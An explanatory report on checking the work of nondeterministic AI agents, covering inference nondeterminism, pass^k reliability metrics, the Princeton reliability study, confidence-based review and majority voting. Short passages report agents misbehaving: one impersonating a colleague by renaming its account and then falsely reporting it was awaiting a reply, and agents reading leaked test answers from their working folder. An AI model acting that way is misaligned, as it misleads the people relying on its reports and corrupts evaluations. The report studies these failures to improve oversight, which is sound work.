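# Verifying the work of nondeterministic AI agents in consequential business processes

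## Why an agent's results vary, and what checking can establish

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools such as databases, payment systems or email. To handle a refund request, for example, it looks up the order, checks the request against the refund policy, issues a payment and writes to the customer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness, the ordinary software that assembles the model's input, executes its tool calls and tracks progress. A run is one complete attempt by an agent at one task. Two runs that start from the same request can end differently, which engineers call nondeterminism. An agent therefore can't be tested the way business software usually is, by trying it on an input once and trusting it on that input from then on.

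Verifying an agent's work means finding out, before people rely on it, whether it is correct or at least within acceptable limits. A check is any procedure that accepts or rejects the work, whether a program, a person or another model carries it out. A check needs a specification or the ground truth to compare the work with. A specification is a written statement, precise enough to test, of what a correct output or a permitted action is. The ground truth is the answer or end state that settles whether the work was correct, and it may come to light only weeks later, when a customer complains.

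A hypothetical company uses an agent to handle 10,000 refund and invoice cases a month. Most cases involve small amounts, and mistakes in them are easy to fix. If a customer gets 20 dollars too little, they write in and the company pays the difference. Mistakes in a few cases are hard to reverse. A payment sent to the wrong bank account may be lost for good, and so may a large refund to someone who never returned the goods. The managers want to know how far they can rely on the agent, given that it might handle the same case differently a second time.

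### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, the software turns the scores into probabilities, and a random draw picks the next token. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw departs from the top-scoring token. At temperature 0, the software always picks the top-scoring token. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, requests to Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5 that set a non-default temperature return an error, so a company that builds on those models cannot turn off the random draw.

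Results vary even at temperature 0 because computers round the numbers inside a model. With three digits of precision, for example, 1,230 plus 23.4 comes to 1,250. Because of this rounding, the order in which numbers are added can change the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it returns 0, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ before adding 0.1, it returns 0.1. A model computes its scores from a very large number of such sums.

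The order of the sums can change between two identical requests because of how servers group requests. To save time, a server processes several customers' requests together as a batch, and the small programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, divide up their sums differently for a batch of two than for a batch of two hundred. The batch size depends on how busy the server is. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, identified this as the main cause. A common explanation had been that the parallel cores of graphics chips can finish in an unpredictable order, but the paper showed that the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one chip, gave exactly the same bits each time. Changing the order of the sums changes the last digits of the scores. This matters only when two candidate tokens are almost tied, because the difference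 then decides which one wins, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on that token.

An AI research lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, they began to differ: 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". The engineers then replaced the kernels with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The new kernels were slower, however. In a separate test with a smaller model, a job that took 26 seconds on the standard software took 55 seconds with the new kernels, or 42 after some improvement.

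Both birthplaces in the Feynman test are correct, so the test doesn't show how often rounding changes anything that matters. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave two models 1,319 school math problems at temperature 0 while the server was lightly, moderately and fully loaded. Load alone changed the text of 790 solutions from one model and the final answer in 33. For the other model, the counts were 484 and 16. Most of the variation was in phrasing, but 33 in 1,319 is 2.5 percent, and at that rate 250 of 10,000 refund decisions would change. Refund cases may not behave like school math, and the models in this test gave single answers without using tools.

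Small differences between runs have more room to grow in agents. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs by three open-weight models on 500 software repair tasks. Pairs of runs typically diverged within the first 1 percent of their text. On one task, at temperature 0, which turns off random sampling, two runs of the same model matched for 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first looked inside a single file and later inserted its code in the wrong place, while the second looked through the whole directory and solved the task. Over all 500 tasks, the same agent's success rate differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst attempts, and temperature 0 did not narrow that spread. In one setup, temperature 0 also cut the success rate from 31.4 to 20.4 percent.

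Khurana (2026), in *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents*, found that 78 percent of data-processing tasks had the same outcome on every run, and that the overall pass rate stayed within 4 points either way. A steady monthly pass rate can therefore hide a group of cases whose outcome depends on when the agent happened to handle them.

The tools and data also change between runs. For example, a payment service may time out, or a supplier's invoices may arrive in a new layout. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with deliberate tool failures and with renamed and reordered data fields. Most of the models handled these changes well, but the tests covered only some of the changes that agents encounter in practice.

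An agent's own earlier run can also change the conditions for the next one. If a run breaks off after issuing a refund and someone restarts it, the money has already been sent, and the new run may send it again. Conventional software guards against this by attaching a key to each request so that the receiving system can recognize a duplicate. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent's model generates its request anew on each attempt, so the retry may differ in form or content and the old key may not match. The refund company should therefore do any repeated testing on a copy of its systems.

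Providers also replace or adjust the models. The model provider Cohere lets customers fix the random draw with a number called a seed, but warns that updates behind the scenes may invalidate the seed. Announced changes can alter behavior too. According to Anthropic's documentation, a request that leaves the "thinking" setting blank runs without preliminary reasoning on Claude Opus 4.8 but with it on Claude Opus 5. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) report in *Measuring Agents in Production* that some teams keep old models running beside new ones because upgrades can break their agents' workflows.

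### Deterministic serving in 2026

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can now remove the rounding effect, though doing so has drawbacks. SGLang, a widely used open-source program for serving models, gained a deterministic mode within two weeks of the Feynman experiment, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced. Its main rival, vLLM, has one too, though *Batch Invariance* still labels it a beta. Qin, Du and colleagues tested both in *Vosti* (2026). On one small Llama model, three of the four configurations reproduced the scores to the last bit. On a small Gemma model, all four showed mismatches, whether the researchers varied the batch, the way the server split up the prompt or its reuse of earlier computation. A mismatch in the last bit may not change any words in the output, but these results show that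 the guarantee depends on the model and the settings.

Deterministic serving slows models down by widely varying amounts. *Detent* puts the delay per token at 1.67 to 10.3 times normal for the built-in deterministic modes, and at 1.04 to 1.17 times for its own research system. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that one request that needs determinism can cut the speed of its whole batch by 56 percent, and suggests this may be why people use deterministic serving mainly for debugging and verification. Most businesses could not switch it on themselves. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 17 built on closed models, where the provider decides how the server does its calculations.

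### Repeating an answer does not make it right

Even if the refund company makes its agent exactly repeatable, the agent can still be wrong. Qin and colleagues, who formally define deterministic serving, note that a system can satisfy their definition and still produce the wrong output. On the math problems, SGLang's deterministic mode produced the same text regardless of load, and one model scored 93.63 percent, about the same as in the ordinary mode. The model got the same 84 of the 1,319 problems wrong every time.

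When an agent's runs are exactly repeatable, an engineer can replay a disputed refund and find the step where it went wrong. But if the agent misreads a clause of the refund policy, it will misread it in every identical case. Running the case again will then give no hint of the error, whereas with an ordinary agent, different results between runs are at least a warning.

Rabanser and colleagues measure an agent's consistency on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. Consistency was low to modest across the 15 models they tested, and the latest models were not reliably more consistent.

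Exact repetition is also limited to identical inputs, and two customers seldom describe a problem in the same words. The same study gave agents five rephrasings of each task with the meaning unchanged. The drop in performance varied widely between models, and for many it was larger than the drop caused by a broken tool. In the study's customer service simulation, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation flagged by a language model that judged the transcripts.

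### What a check can establish

Managers who ask whether they can trust the agent may be asking any of four questions, and each calls for its own evidence.

| What the check establishes | In the refund company | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| This output is right | The refund equals what the customer paid for the returned goods | Every other case |
| This action is permitted | The refund is under the limit and goes to the original card | Whether the customer was owed a refund at all |
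| This batch has few errors | A random sample of July's cases contains almost no mistakes | Which of the unsampled cases are wrong |
| This agent usually succeeds | The agent solves a set of test cases again and again | Today's case, and next month's model |

One kind of evidence cannot replace another. A payment can satisfy every rule about limits and cards and still go to a customer who kept the goods. An agent that succeeds 99 percent of the time will get about 100 of the 10,000 cases wrong, and the success rate can't be used to identify them. Tests can measure an agent's average success or, more strictly, its probability of succeeding on all *k* runs of the same task, which researchers write as pass^*k*. Evidence that the batch has few errors may be enough for the small refunds, but for a 50,000-dollar invoice the managers will want to know that this particular payment is right.

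A check can err by passing work that is wrong (a false acceptance) or by stopping work that is right (a false rejection). An escaped error is one that passes every check and reaches the people who rely on the work.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the agent gets 3 percent of the 10,000 cases wrong, which is 300, and that a check stops 80 percent of the wrong cases and 5 percent of the correct ones. The check catches 240 errors and misses 60. It also stops 485 of the 9,700 correct cases, so about two thirds of the 725 cases sent to the reviewer contain no error. A stricter check would miss fewer errors but stop more correct cases.

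If a second check also catches 80 percent of errors, and its misses are unrelated to the first check's, it catches 48 of the remaining 60 and 12 escape. If both checks miss exactly the same cases, all 60 still escape and the second check adds nothing. Errors that tend to fall on the same cases are called correlated, and measuring each check's accuracy separately doesn't show how correlated their errors are.

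It also matters what a check examines, because one that reads the record of a run may catch an error long before the result arrives. Wang and colleagues used a language model to trace the failures in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems to their origins. The typical error entered about a fifth of the way into the run. In 72 percent of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88 percent of those, no agent acted on it. The paper also describes a run from outside that sample, in which an agent needed to ask a colleague a question over the company chat. The agent renamed its own account to the colleague's name instead of searching the directory for the colleague, sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. It is unknown how many false rejections a check of the record would cause, since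 the study included only failed runs, and successful runs may also contain many stray contradictions.

### How companies check their agents today

The best picture of current practice comes from Pan and colleagues, who surveyed 306 agent developers between July and October 2025 and kept the 86 responses about systems in production or in a pilot. Only 31 respondents answered the question about evaluation methods, and they could choose more than one. Of those 31, 23 (74 percent) use human review, 52 percent use language models as judges, and 42 percent use fixed rules. The paper's most quoted figure is that 74 percent depend primarily on human evaluation, but the answers don't establish whether human review is their main check. The sample leans toward the researchers' own professional networks, and models have improved a good deal since the survey.

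The rest of the survey suggests that teams get reliability largely by limiting what agents do on their own. In 68 percent of the systems, an agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes. Some agents described in the interviews can read data but not change it, and some propose an action for an expert to approve. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no fixed set of test cases with known answers. In some fields, teams find out late whether an agent was right. For example, a team whose agent helps with insurance approvals learns of a mistake when a claim loses money or a patient's treatment is delayed.

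Some teams limit how much experts must review by having a model score its confidence in each result. An expert then reviews the doubtful results and a random sample of the confident ones. The random sample is needed because the confidence scores may not separate good work from bad. When Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their own work, recent models did this better than earlier ones in simulated customer service but not on general research tasks.

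In a survey of 27 AI product companies, *AlphaEval* (2026) found that 63 percent had little confidence that a model update improved their product, and about a quarter had no explicit criteria for judging it. The volume of work also makes checking harder. Gregor Stewart, chief AI officer of the security firm SentinelOne, described the result to Oreskovic (2026), in *Agentic AI systems are doing more and more work*, as "so much work to audit, that you can't truly be accountable". The refund company has not quite reached that point, since checking all 10,000 cases by hand, at five minutes each, would take 833 hours a month, or about five people working full time.

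## A refund agent run many times: measuring whether it succeeds every time

The refund company can test whether its agent handles the same case correctly every time by running the case repeatedly on a copy of its systems and counting the successes. This requires a known right answer and a customer who wants the same thing on every run. Sierra, which builds customer service agents, released a simulated service desk with both in June 2024. Researchers have used it and its successors to test agents since.

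### A simulated service desk

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) sets up two customer service desks, one for a shop and one for an airline. The shop has 500 customers, 1,000 orders and 115 test tasks, and the airline has 2,000 reservations and 50 tasks. The agent receives a policy document and about a dozen tools for looking things up or changing the database, for example by canceling a reservation. The tools block a few forbidden actions, such as charging a card that isn't in the customer's profile. Other rules appear only in the policy document, so the agent has to work out for itself, for instance, how many bags a passenger may check for free.

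A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent never sees. In one shop task it plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per order, so she can't do both. She wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. The agent has to work out both amounts, $54.04 and $41.64, tell her what they are, and refund the bottle to her credit card. The customer's wording changes from run to run, but the right answer stays the same. To find ambiguous tasks, the researchers ran every shop task more than 40 times and examined those that the agent rarely or never solved.

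When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the target state and searches the agent's messages for the required figures. The run counts as a success only if both checks pass. This grading is fast and requires no judgment, but it misses some policy violations. For example, if the agent processes Davis's return without asking her to confirm it, the agent has broken the shop's policy, but the run can still count as a success.

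In 2024 the best model, GPT-4o, solved 61.2 percent of the shop tasks and 35.2 percent of the airline tasks. Yao and colleagues examined 36 of its failed shop runs. In 55 percent of them, the agent had filled in a wrong detail or given the customer wrong or incomplete information. In 25 percent it had taken the wrong kind of action, and in 19 percent it had dealt with only part of the request. When the researchers removed the policy document, the success rate on shop tasks fell by only 4.4 points, so the agent had probably relied mostly on common sense. On airline tasks, where the rules are less intuitive, it fell from 33.2 to 10.8 percent.

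Models have improved much since then. In *J-tau*, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) ran recent models on the revised English version, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.3 percent on the airline tasks and 84.5 percent on the shop tasks. On their Japanese version, Claude Fable 5 scored 90.7 percent on the airline tasks and 99.4 percent on the newer mobile phone support tasks.

Sierra has since added a bank's service desk, where the agent must find the relevant rules in a large collection of internal documents. Qwen3.8 Max leads Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3 percent, just ahead of Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3. Agents do even worse on longer jobs. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 106 office workflows, most of them over 100 steps long, and the best model fully completed 3.8 percent.

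### Succeeding on every run

These scores are all averages, so they don't show whether the agent fails now and then on every task or always on the same few. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^*k*, a stricter measure that requires success on all *k* runs. If the runs are independent and the agent's success rate on a task is *p*, then pass^*k* for that task is *p^k*. The score for a whole test is the average of *p^k* over its tasks.

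Two imaginary agents both have an average success rate of 90 percent. The erratic agent succeeds nine times in ten on every task. The predictable agent always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth.

| | Erratic agent | Predictable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| Success on all of 8 runs (pass^8) | 43% | 90% |
| At least one success in 8 runs | over 99.99% | 90% |
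| Consistency, (2*p* − 1)², averaged over tasks | 0.64 | 1 |

If each agent handles 10,000 refund cases once, both get about 1,000 wrong, so pass^8 doesn't measure the number of errors in a month's work. It matters for two other reasons. One is fairness, because the erratic agent may refuse one customer a refund and grant it to another in exactly the same position. Rabanser and colleagues point out that this can damage a company's reputation and expose it to legal claims.

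The other reason is that the predictable agent's failures are easier to manage. Testing can show that it always fails on, say, orders paid partly with a gift card, and the company can send those orders to a person. An engineer can also reproduce the failure at will and see whether a change has fixed it. The erratic agent could fail on any order, so the company would have to check every order. But the predictable agent loses this advantage if the cases it fails on have nothing recognizable in common.

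The erratic agent does better when someone can run it several times and keep only a successful result. Programmers can often do this, because they can test each version of the code before using it. This usually isn't possible with a refund agent working on live accounts, because the first attempt may already have sent the money.

GPT-4o's pass^8 in the shop was just under 25 percent. If it had succeeded 61.2 percent of the time on every task, its pass^8 would have been 2 percent, so its failures were clustered on certain tasks. The clustering can be much stronger in newer models. CAR-bench, a test of in-car assistants, shows Claude Opus 4.6 succeeding in 67 percent of runs on average and on all three runs in 58 percent of tasks. An agent with a 67 percent chance of success on every task would succeed on all three runs only 30 percent of the time.

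### Estimating pass^*k* from a few runs

Nobody knows an agent's true success rate on a task, so researchers estimate pass^*k* from a limited number of runs. If the agent succeeds in *c* out of *n* runs, the estimate is

C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. The formula looks at every possible group of *k* runs and gives the share of groups in which all the runs succeeded. With nine successes in ten runs and *k* = 8, there are 45 possible groups. Nine of them leave out the failed run, so the estimate is 9/45, or 20 percent.

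Raising the observed success rate to the eighth power gives an estimate that is too high on average, as Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. With this shortcut, an observed rate of 90 percent gives 43 percent. But suppose the true rate is 90 percent and many testers each do ten runs. About a third of them see ten successes and report 100 percent, and these high results raise the average more than the low ones reduce it. Across all the testers, the shortcut averages 55 percent, while the formula with groups averages the correct 43 percent.

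Any single estimate can still be far off. In this example, the formula's estimate is 100 percent if the tester sees ten successes, 20 percent for nine and 2 percent for eight. A perfect record from a few runs also proves little. An agent that succeeds only 55 percent of the time on a case will still pass all five runs in one five-run test out of twenty, though its chance of eight successes in a row is below 1 percent. To rule out a success rate under 90 percent with 95 percent confidence, the company would need 29 successes in a row on that case.

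Averaging over many tasks helps, but only if there are enough different tasks. For *M* tasks with *N* runs each, Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of the average success rate as

(*v* + *w*/*N*) / *M*,

where *v* measures how much the true success rates differ between tasks and *w* is the average of *p*(1 − *p*), the randomness within a task. The square root of this is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth. Extra runs reduce only the second term. With 26 tasks and five runs each, the erratic agent's average would have a standard error of 2.6 points and the predictable agent's 5.9. A thousand runs per task would bring the erratic agent's close to zero and leave the predictable agent's at 5.9, because the uncertainty comes entirely from which tasks happened to be in the test.

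Testers who treat repeated runs of the same task as independent evidence will be overconfident. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, Milletarì and Kundu got a standard error of 7.3 points when they accounted for which runs came from the same task, and 2.5 when they treated all 400 runs as independent. For the refund company, running 100 different cases five times each would give a better estimate of the agent's average success rate than running 10 cases 50 times each. To learn whether one particular kind of case is safe to leave to the agent, the company has to test that kind many times.

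Results for individual tasks are also worth keeping when the company changes its agent. Milletarì and Kundu tested a Qwen model on 104 bank support tasks before and after extra training. The average success rate rose from 47.9 to 62.4 percent, but the observed rate fell on 28 of the tasks. Some of those drops will be due to chance, but a manager who saw only the average would not know to check them.

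### How the runs differ along the way

Two runs can also reach the same result by different routes. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) had six models do each of 19 office tasks ten times, using simulated tools that always returned the same output for the same input. The models were fairly old, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The sequences of tools used in two runs were 87 percent alike on average, but the details the agents entered into the tools, such as search terms and dates, were only 69 percent alike. When two runs diverged, they did so within the first two steps in 60 percent of cases.

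Combinations of model and task whose runs used very similar tool sequences had a success rate of 90.2 percent, compared with 61.2 percent for the rest. Differences in the details did not predict failure. Yagubyan therefore suggests comparing tool sequences across runs as an easy way to spot possible failures without knowing the correct answers. A company could, for example, flag a refund run in which the agent issued the payment before looking up the order.

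Yagubyan also calls the variation in details benign, which is doubtful for refunds. Many of the differences in the study were harmless, like writing "alice" instead of "Alice" in a search. But a refund of $540.40 instead of $54.04 uses the same tool at the same step, so a monitor that compares only the sequence of tools would miss the error. Wrong details or information caused more than half of GPT-4o's failures in the simulated shop.

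The details were 52 percent alike on deliberately vague tasks, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", compared with 72 percent on clear ones. That gap was larger than the differences between models, so a company may gain more consistency by writing clearer instructions than by switching models.

### The Princeton reliability study

The Princeton study by Rabanser and colleagues, published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, measures more than success. The researchers tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026 on 26 of the airline tasks and 165 tasks from GAIA, a test in which an assistant searches the web and reads files to answer factual questions. Each model attempted every task five times, at temperature 0 where the provider allowed it. The researchers then calculated twelve measures in four groups.

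| Group | What the researchers measured | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether five runs had the same outcome, similar actions and similar costs | Low to modest; smaller models often did as well as larger ones or better |
| Robustness | How much success fell when tools failed, data formats changed or users rephrased the request | Small losses from failures and format changes; rephrasing hurt some models much more than others |
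| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence in its work matched the results | Clear progress in some respects, little in others |
| Safety | How often the agent broke rules, and how serious the violations were | Fewer violations in recent models, and most were not severe |

For the robustness tests, the researchers gave each tool call a 20 percent chance of failing, most often by timing out. In the consistency tests, agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Yagubyan found the order more stable, possibly because most of the tasks in that study took only two or three tool calls.

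The study's main conclusion is that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months while success rates rose steadily. Reliability improved moderately at the service desk and hardly at all on GAIA. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, this score ranges from 0.69 to 0.87, while success rates range from 16.7 to 80.0 percent. The score's range is narrow partly because robustness makes up a third of it, and even the weakest agent gets 0.84 for robustness, which left little room to improve. Predictability varies far more, from 0.43 to 0.84.

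Rabanser and colleagues argue for measuring reliability separately from accuracy because two agents with equal success rates can fail in very different ways. They accept that an agent that is always right is also always consistent, but note that current agents are far from perfect. On the dashboard, the most accurate agent ranks only third for reliability. However, a high consistency score doesn't by itself show that an agent works well. The least accurate agent gets 0.80 for consistency of outcome, the fifth-best result of the 15, because it repeatedly fails at the same tasks.

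To measure safety, the researchers had GPT-4o read the full record of each run and look for violations. This can catch problems that comparing databases misses, such as an agent that changes a booking correctly but never verifies the caller's identity. The most common violation for every model was a wrong charge or refund, such as refunding more than the customer paid or applying the wrong credit. The newest models had the lowest share of runs with any violation. The researchers list GPT-4o's own mistakes as a limitation. They also left safety out of the overall score, because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and does serious damage in the other 1 percent.

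The newest models in the study are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The dashboard still shows 15 agents and has no results for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 or anything later. The team notes on the dashboard that it has not had a chance to test Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 do well in the tests by Yano and colleagues, but the scores are averages over three runs, so they don't show whether the newer models have become more consistent.

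### Using the agent's confidence to decide what a person checks

Using an agent's confidence to choose which cases a person reviews works only if the agent tends to be less confident in the cases it gets wrong. The Princeton researchers asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing a task, with the whole conversation still in view. They then examined two easily confused properties.

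Calibration means an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, so about 80 percent of the cases it rates at 80 percent are right. Discrimination means the agent gives higher confidence to the cases it got right than to those it got wrong. To measure discrimination, researchers pair every right case with every wrong case and calculate the share of pairs in which the right case has the higher confidence. A score of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect.

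An agent can be well calibrated without discriminating between its right and wrong decisions, and it can discriminate without being well calibrated. Suppose an agent is right in 90 percent of refund cases and states 90 percent confidence every time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings are useless for choosing cases to review. Another agent might state 99 percent confidence whenever it is right and 95 percent whenever it is wrong. It is badly overconfident about its errors, but the company could catch all of them by reviewing every case rated below 97 percent. Choosing which cases a person should review depends on discrimination. Calibration matters when someone relies on the stated number itself, for example by approving every payment rated above 95 percent.

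Recent models are much better calibrated, and the Claude models stood out for calibration in both tests. Discrimination improved only on the service desk, and on GAIA some of the newest models discriminate worse than older ones. Combined discrimination scores on the dashboard range from 0.54 to 0.75, and the most accurate agent has the lowest score.

The number of errors the refund company would catch with these scores depends on how the ratings are distributed. Suppose the agent gets 1,000 of 10,000 cases wrong, staff can review 2,000, and the ratings of right and wrong cases follow two bell curves of equal width. If staff picked cases at random, they would see about 200 of the errors. If they reviewed the 2,000 cases with the lowest confidence, they would see about 240 errors if the discrimination score were 0.54 and about 500 if it were 0.75. So even with the best score in the study, about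 half the errors would be in cases nobody reviews. The company would also have to find its own cutoff by comparing the agent's ratings with the results of cases people have already checked.

### Errors in the answer key

All of these measurements depend on the answer key, and the one for the airline tasks was often wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier team had found errors in the other 24. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the 26 remaining tasks, some answers had incorrect passenger details, some required the agent to cancel a flight that the policy did not allow it to cancel, and some tasks involved dates that had already passed.

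Success rates rose considerably when the researchers dropped the faulty tasks. Calibration also improved, since a wrong answer key makes a rightly confident agent look overconfident. Consistency did not reliably improve, which makes sense because an agent that gives the right answer five times still scores as perfectly consistent when a wrong key marks it as failing each time.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports a more basic problem. An agent that returned only empty responses scored 38 percent on the airline tasks, ahead of an agent built on GPT-4o. Many of these tasks are requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes. For these tasks, the correct final database is identical to the starting one, so an agent that does nothing passes.

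Sierra has since corrected many tasks, but Yano and colleagues found that about 10 percent of the airline and shop tasks in the revised version were still invalid. In some, the customer's instructions didn't specify which of several cards to use, so matching the answer key was a matter of luck. The scoring program also left out runs in which the agent kept returning empty or garbled output, instead of counting them as failures. This barely affected strong models, but one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, scored 93.3 percent on the airline tasks with the flaw and 28.7 percent without it.

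Agents can sometimes see a test's answers. In December 2025, a Princeton team removed one type of agent's results from its *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard because the worked examples in the agent's instructions included tasks from the test. The team also found that agents taking GAIA could find the correct answers in a file in their working folder or in online copies of the test, and blocked both routes before the final version of the study.

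The refund company's own test cases will probably have similar faults. Before trusting a score, the company can run an agent that does nothing and count how many cases it passes. If 30 percent of the cases are requests the agent should refuse, the idle agent will pass them all unless the grading also requires a message giving the customer the correct reason. The company can also have a person read the cases that a good agent fails on every run, since a wrong answer key would produce the same result.

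## A million steps without an error: voting across repeated runs

If an agent handles a case correctly on only some runs, a company can run it several times and act on the most common result. During these runs, the agent must only propose actions such as refunds, not carry them out.

### Keeping the most common answer

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced this method for language models in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* and called it self-consistency. They randomly sampled 40 answers to each question, ignored the reasoning and kept the most common final answer. One question asks how far apart Henry's two stops are on a 60-mile bike trip if he stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. When Google's PaLM model always picked the top-scoring token, it answered 40 because it left out the last 15 miles. Its sampled solutions reached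 the right answer, 25, in different ways. One subtracted both distances from 60, and another placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. On a large set of school math problems, voting raised PaLM's score from 56.5 to 74.4 percent. Five or ten samples were enough for most of the gain.

Voting requires answers that a program can compare. Two runs that both propose a refund of $54.04 agree, but deciding whether two apology emails agree takes judgment. The refund company could use voting for the amount and the account, and have a single run write the email.

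For voting to work, the right answer must also be the most likely one, though it doesn't need a majority. Suppose the agent finds the right amount in 40 percent of runs, and its mistakes are spread over many amounts, none of which comes up more than 15 percent of the time. With enough runs, the right amount will almost certainly win. But if the agent forgets the same restocking fee in 45 percent of runs, and so gets the same wrong amount each time, extra runs make that amount more likely to win. Voting also can't produce an answer the model never gives. UL2, the smallest model in the 2022 study, scored 0 percent on a puzzle about joining the last letters of words, with or without voting.

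### Twenty disks, a million moves

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied voting to every step of a very long task. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). In an earlier study, models that had to write out the whole solution usually managed five or six disks, and beyond that their success rate fell to zero. A model that makes a mistake on 1 percent of steps will typically fail after about 100 steps.

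The researchers used a new call to the model for each move. The prompt contained the rules, the previous move, the current position and a fixed procedure. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model was to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it was to make the only legal move with another disk. The model returned its move and the new position, and the software passed both to the next call. The prompt did not grow during the game because it left out all earlier moves.

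For each step, the software collected answers until one was *k* votes ahead of every other. It discarded any answer that exceeded 750 tokens or broke the required format, and asked for a new one. The researchers chose not to repair the formatting because they had noticed that long or malformed answers often came with confused reasoning. About 10 percent of answers longer than 700 tokens were wrong, compared with roughly 1 in 1,000 of the shorter ones.

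### How large a lead is enough

Suppose each answer is right with probability *p* and all the wrong answers are identical, which is the worst case for the vote. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer *k* ahead. If every right vote in it becomes wrong and every wrong vote becomes right, the new sequence ends with the wrong answer *k* ahead. The original has *k* more right votes and *k* fewer wrong ones, so it is (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k* times as likely. The same ratio holds for every such pair of sequences, so it also gives the odds that the right answer wins. The probability of winning is therefore

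1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

If errors are also independent from one step to the next, the chance of getting all *s* steps right is

(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)^(−*s*),

which is the formula that Meyerson and colleagues give for a task split into single steps. For a million steps and a model that is right 99 percent of the time, it gives these results:

| Required lead | Average votes per step | Chance of a million correct steps |
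|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | practically zero |
| 2 | 2.0 | practically zero |
| 3 | 3.1 | 36% |
| 4 | 4.1 | 99% |

Raising the lead from 3 to 4 adds about a third to the cost and makes success almost certain. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a lead of 6 would be enough for a billion steps.

Voting is this cheap only because the steps are so small. If each run covers many steps, two runs agree only when they match on all of them. By the paper's cost formula, if a model is 99 percent accurate on each step and the required lead stays the same, the task would cost about 2.7 times as much with 100 steps per run as with one, and about 23,000 times as much with 1,000.

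### The cost, and a step that took 18 votes

To choose a model, the researchers measured error rates on a sample of steps and estimated the cost of a 95 percent chance of a perfect solution with each model. Among the closed models, GPT-4.1 nano had the lowest price per token and o3-mini made the fewest errors, but GPT-4.1 mini had the lowest expected cost, by thousands of dollars. An open-weight model, gpt-oss-20B, would have been cheaper, but the service that hosted it was less dependable. The most expensive reasoning models would have cost more even if they never made a mistake, because the task needs a million calls. Cognizant (2025), whose AI lab led the work, says the small models gave the most reliability per dollar.

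With GPT-4.1 mini and a required lead of three votes, the system made more than three million calls and got every move right. Most steps needed only three votes, and the number of undecided steps fell steeply with each further round. A few steps took more than five votes, and step 10,241 took 18.

At that step, the prompt listed the disks on one peg from bottom to top, beginning with 14 and ending with 2. The two wrong answers printed in the paper treated 14 as the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it. One put disk 13 at the start of the list and the other put it at the end, so the software counted them as different answers. If it had compared only the moves, it would have counted them as votes for the same wrong answer.

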